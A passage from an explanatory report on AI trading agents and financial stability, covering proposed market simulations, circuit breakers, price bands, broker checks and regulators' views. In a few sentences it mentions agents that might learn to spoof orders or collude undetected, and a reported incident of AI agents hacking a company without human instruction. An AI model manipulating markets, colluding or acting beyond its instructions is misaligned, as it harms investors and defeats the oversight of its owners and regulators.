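The simulation should also run for several calm months before the shock. In the existing one-hour market, every agent starts with a position the researchers chose. A longer run would show whether agents sell more puts as their track records improve, and how much risk they have built up by the time prices fall.

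Four versions of the market would separate the possible causes:

1. No option sellers.
2. Sellers with full cash backing and no exit rule.
3. Sellers on margin, with a conventional algorithm that buys the put back when its price doubles.
4. Sellers on margin, with language models that choose when to exit.

Each version should face the same shocks, including a crash that reverses within an hour and a decline that lasts for months. The researchers should record the accounts' losses separately from the fall in the share price, since the accounts in the second version could lose money in a long decline and still steady the market. The difference between the third and fourth versions would show what the AI agents add. If both crashed equally badly, the borrowing and forced exits would be the cause, and replacing the agents with conventional algorithms would not make the market safer.

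## Circuit breakers, trading limits and what regulators propose for AI agents

Exchanges and brokers already have controls that could interrupt some of the selling in those simulated crashes. Most were introduced after a real crash. They mostly apply to orders regardless of who or what sends them, so they cover many of an AI agent's trades even though nobody wrote them with AI agents in mind.

| Control | What triggers it | What happens |
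|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker (US) | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at 7 and 13 percent, and for the day at 20 percent |
| Limit Up-Limit Down (US) | A share's price reaches the edge of a moving band, usually 5 percent from its recent average for large companies | No trades outside the band, and a five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
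| Market access rule (US) | An order breaks a limit set by the broker | The broker's system blocks the order |
| RTS 6 (EU) | An order breaks the firm's limits, or staff intervene | The firm's system blocks the order or cancels all its waiting orders |
| Margin and options approval | The account holds too little money, or the customer lacks approval for that kind of option | The broker rejects the order, or later closes positions |

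### Halting the whole market

A *circuit breaker* is an exchange rule that pauses trading after a price move of a set size. The US had a market-wide one in 2010, but it was not triggered on 6 May. At the time, the first halt required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which was down about 9 percent at its lowest. After 2:30 p.m., only a 20 percent fall would have stopped trading.

Today's circuit-breaker thresholds took effect in 2013. Had they applied in 2010, the S&P 500's fall of up to 8.6 percent would have halted trading at around 2:45. The index was close to its low by then, so a halt would have prevented little of its fall. But it would have prevented the trades a few minutes later in which shares such as Accenture sold for a cent. It would also have stopped Waddell & Reed's sell program, which aimed to sell 9 percent of trading volume and so would have sold nothing while trading was halted.

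A fall in one company's shares doesn't trigger the market-wide circuit breaker, but it is enough to ruin a client who has sold puts on margin. Holders of XIV lost nearly everything on a day when the S&P 500 fell about 4 percent, too little to trigger the circuit breaker. The first two thresholds also don't apply after 3:25 p.m., and crypto exchanges have no equivalent system.

A halt does not create buyers either. US exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, including on 16 March, when the S&P 500 still finished 12 percent down. A halt gives people time to decide whether prices are too low, and that time could also matter for slow AI agents. An agent that takes four minutes per decision could make three decisions during a 15-minute halt, but none during a five-second pause like CME's in 2010. If many agents decide to sell during a halt, though, their orders will all be waiting when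 trading resumes.

### Price bands for single shares

The Limit Up-Limit Down bands, also in use since 2013, would have made the one-cent trades of 2010 impossible. They only allow trades within a set distance of the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for smaller ones. The SEC had already dealt with stub quotes in late 2010 by approving rules that require market makers to quote within a set distance of the market price.

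The bands are much weaker against a steady fall, because they move down with the price. If a share loses r percent a minute, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago. The share is then about

2.5 × r percent

below the average, so it has to fall 2 percent a minute to reach a 5 percent band. At 1 percent a minute, it could lose 26 percent in half an hour without a pause. On 6 May 2010, SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, was probably only 3 to 4 percent below its five-minute average at the worst moment. The bands would have rescued individual shares but might not have interrupted the fall in the index. The same lag explains why the exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's simulation removed only about half of the amplification.

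The bands apply to every order in the share, so an AI agent can't avoid them. Options exchanges generally halt trading in a share's options while the share itself is halted, so an agent trying to buy back a put has to wait.

On 24 August 2015, trading pauses contributed to steep falls in some ETFs. Chinese shares had plunged overnight, and the US market opened sharply lower, with many shares opening late or pausing within minutes. Arbitrageurs normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but they pulled back because they could not reliably value or hedge ETFs while some of the holdings were not trading. Some ETFs traded more than 30 percent below the previous close, although the shares they held had fallen far less. Stop-loss orders turned into market orders at those prices.

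SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and ETFs that day, mostly in ETFs. Each pause removed a price that traders needed to value something else. Some pauses interrupted the recovery, because an ETF that had reopened far too low soon hit the upper limit of its new price band. The market-wide circuit breaker, which would have halted all trading at once, was not triggered because the S&P 500 was down only about 5 percent at its lowest.

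Exchanges have since changed how shares reopen, which makes such chains of pauses less likely. But the bands also depend on correct data. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the published bands set off pauses in about 40 New York-listed shares. Berkshire Hathaway's A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, traded at $185.10, and the exchange later cancelled those trades.

### Selling before the halt

A trader who must raise cash today and expects a trading halt has good reason to sell before it starts. If enough traders do so, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

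China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On its first day, 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. On 7 January, prices fell through both limits again, and the market was open for less than half an hour in total. The regulator then suspended the rule.

Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the selling. The thresholds were also unusually close together. An industry review of the four US halts in March 2020 found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges that run the halts took part in that review, but the result is plausible because the first two US thresholds, 7 and 13 percent, are far apart.

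Traders who can't wait, such as a client facing a margin call, have the most reason to rush to exit before a halt, while a client with a cash-secured put has no reason to care whether the market is open. AI agents could strengthen this rush if many of them knew the rule and decided to exit when the market had fallen 6 percent. This is speculation, but an experiment could test it by telling only some agents about the circuit breaker.

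### Checks on each order

The market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. Before a broker sends an order to an exchange, its system must check that the order won't put the customer over a preset credit limit and doesn't appear to be a duplicate or to have the wrong price or size. The broker must control these checks directly. A limit written into an AI agent's instructions doesn't satisfy the rule, and the agent can't override the broker's check.

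The SEC's market access rule would not have stopped Waddell & Reed's sell program, because the rule covers shares and options and the program traded futures. Even a similar rule for futures would probably have let the orders through, because each was small, close to the market price and from a customer who could pay. Likewise, if a thousand retail agents each sell 100 shares, every order passes and the market has to absorb 100,000 shares. The rule also depends on brokers applying it properly. The SEC brought its first case under the rule over Knight Capital's runaway orders of 2012.

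The EU's *RTS 6* rules have applied since 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm. Firms must test their algorithms (including for stressed markets), limit the size and number of orders, and monitor trading in real time. They also need a *kill switch*, a control outside the trading program that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's waiting orders on every exchange.

A good stress test might have done more than anything else to prevent the 2010 crash. Simulating an hour of soaring volume and disappearing bids would have exposed the flaw in the sell program's rule. A kill switch would have helped only if somebody had chosen to use it within a few minutes, even though the program was doing exactly what its user had asked. Several trading firms did shut their systems down that afternoon, which removed their bids from the market. A kill switch can therefore protect the firm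 that uses it but hurt the market if that firm was buying.

For an option seller, it may not even protect the account. The puts already sold stay open, and any order waiting at the exchange to buy one back is gone.

RTS 6 applies to a retail client's agent only indirectly, because the client isn't an investment firm. ESMA defines algorithmic trading broadly, so the rules probably cover a broker that supplies the agent. It's less clear whether they apply when the client connects an agent from elsewhere.

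### Margin and options approval

The controls that matter most to a client running the wheel are the broker's own. US brokers have to ask about a customer's finances, experience and aims before allowing options trades, and they usually grant approval in levels. Covered calls and cash-secured puts need only a low level, while uncovered calls need the highest. An agent trades under its owner's approval, so a low level is good protection, for instance against an agent that tries to sell a second call on the same shares, which would be uncovered.

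But brokers base the approval on what the customer knows. An experienced options trader could hand a fully approved account to an agent that leaves out the protective leg of a spread, and the broker's questionnaire would not cover the agent's competence.

Neither options approval nor margin requirements would have slowed the sell program in 2010. Margin requirements can worsen a crash, because margin calls force clients to buy back puts as prices fall. A higher initial deposit would reduce the size of the position and the chance of a forced exit, but it would also reduce income in calm months.

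### A kill switch for AI trading?

All these rules are in force. On AI agents in particular, officials have so far offered mainly warnings and questions.

In *Agents of change*, delivered at a central bankers' conference in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading market-wide "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Breeden raised this as a subject for research, and the Bank has not proposed it as a rule. Breeden also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into agents' objectives.

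A kill switch for AI trading would be hard to design. An exchange has no reliable way to tell an order chosen by a customer's agent from one chosen by the customer. Stopping all trading avoids that problem, but then the kill switch is just another circuit breaker. Stopping only the agents would remove any that were buying and leave in place the stop-losses they had placed with brokers. In simulation, freezing agents' other orders was useless when their stop-losses could still execute.

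At the same conference, Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's work on financial sector surveillance, warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that high-speed automated trading may spread to less liquid markets, where trading is private or split among many venues. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well there. The bitcoin liquidations of October 2025 support the concern about split markets, since a forced sale on one exchange could trigger others elsewhere and no single exchange could halt them all.

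### Warnings and evidence

Jonathan Hall has been warning about AI traders since before customers could connect agents to their brokerage accounts. He is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system. His May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), considered how firms' AI models could endanger financial stability. According to Global Trading's article of the same title, Hall was concerned that "deep trading agents" might amplify outside shocks or collude in ways that escape detection, and he said that heads of trading would be held responsible if things went wrong.

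In October 2025, however, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Hall described the job as monitoring whether AI use was growing as expected and whether the Bank had missed a risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026, Hall was again warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

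These statements are consistent because the warnings are about what agents could do, while the reassurance was about what they were doing at the time. Simulations such as those of Dou and colleagues support the possibility of collusion. Nobody has yet shown AI trading agents causing a crash in a real market.

Adrian (2026), in the July essay *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, asks supervisors to find out where firms use AI and how far it leads them to trade alike. Adrian predicts that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information, but also calls AI's effect on trading so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive" and says it probably improves liquidity in normal conditions. Adrian's main evidence for the danger is IMF research in which some AI-based funds changed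 their holdings much faster than traditional ones. Fast trading can deepen a fall or cushion it, depending on whether the funds sell or buy as prices drop.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says recent incidents show how hard it is to align and control both individual AI agents and groups of them. Its summary connects this mainly to cyber and operational risk. The amplification it describes in actual markets has a more familiar source, hedge funds cutting positions they had bought with borrowed money, which seems to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

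Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee considers the use of trading agents in systemically important functions still limited, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority. It also cites an October survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Some 80 percent used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46 percent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 percent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy.

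About 100 firms completed the full survey, so that 2 percent is roughly two firms. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Financial Times report. The article also says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. The four firms presumably mean language-model agents, since trading firms have used other learned models for years.

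The survey covers firms' own agents but not those that customers connect to their accounts. Retail investors with a couple of thousand dollars each may therefore be giving language models more freedom to trade than large banks do. This is less worrying for the market than for the investors. The survey also found a weakness that could affect many firms at once. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth.

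The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries but can't make binding rules, has concentrated on how firms manage AI. Its 12 recommended practices cover management oversight, testing and incident handling. Its chair's August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers was also about AI, but its concerns were investment in AI companies, rising leverage and the control of advanced models that could be used in cyberattacks, according to *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026). The leverage, which includes borrowing by retail investors, is a more immediate danger to someone selling puts on margin than anything an agent might learn to do.

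### Who answers for a customer's agent

In the US, the argument is mostly about who is responsible for an agent's trades. Robinhood states in its terms that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders their agents place.

Seven House Democrats sent the SEC a letter in June 2026 with 13 questions about AI trading agents (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's legal duties, when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC has required position limits, order-size limits or approval of trades. In one question about the danger to the market, they ask whether the SEC has studied herding among agents trained on similar data, but they cite no evidence that such herding has happened.

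It also urges the SEC to revisit the issues in a 2023 proposal on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, which the agency withdrew in 2025. That proposal dealt with conflicts of interest, such as software that steers customers towards trades that profit the broker. It would do little about thousands of agents that have no such conflicts but all buy back the same put.

The members of Congress asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August, and none seems to have appeared since. According to the post, agencies often answer letters from the minority party late, privately or never, so the lack of a public reply is weak evidence of the SEC's views.

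In May, before the letter, the SEC's chairman set out a general position on AI in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026). He rejected the idea that AI needs an entirely new set of rules and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Under that principle, a broker that builds an agent is responsible for the agent's outcomes. As elmerdata.ai notes, it is much less clear who has deployed the tool when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two.

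The SEC then planned a public roundtable on AI for 9 November, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026). The SEC aimed to gather views that might inform later action, before making any proposal.

Market manipulation raises a harder legal question because US law often requires proof that somebody meant to deceive. Navinder Sarao's orders were spoofing because he placed them intending to cancel them. An agent rewarded for profit might learn to do the same even if neither its owner nor its developer wanted it to. Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asks in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what could replace intent if no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction.

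### Whether the present rules are enough

The case for leaving the rules alone is fairly strong at the current scale. An agent's order is subject to the same broker checks and price bands as any other order, and the roughly $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts can't move the S&P 500 much. Atkins argues that rules tied to today's technology would become outdated, citing electronic trading in the 1990s, when the SEC issued guidance case by case before writing a framework. The industry agrees, and GFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and other capital markets firms, generally supported the FSB's draft practices, particularly because they let firms adapt their existing controls.

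In January 2026, British MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised regulators' "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). Breeden also doubts that the existing approach will last. The current rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything they do.

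Both sides are partly right, because the rules are much better at limiting one account than many accounts together. A broker can already stop an agent from selling an uncovered call, but no rule in the table requires anyone to count how many agents have sold the same put or would exit at the same price. The exchange-wide controls act only after prices have fallen.

Recording whether an AI agent chose a trade would be cheaper than building a new kill switch. After 2010, US regulators required a database of stock and options orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so that they could reconstruct a crash without months of work. It doesn't appear to include this information. Robinhood already keeps agents in separate accounts, so it could mark their orders without guessing. Brokers that let agents trade in ordinary accounts would first have to separate the agents' orders from their customers'.
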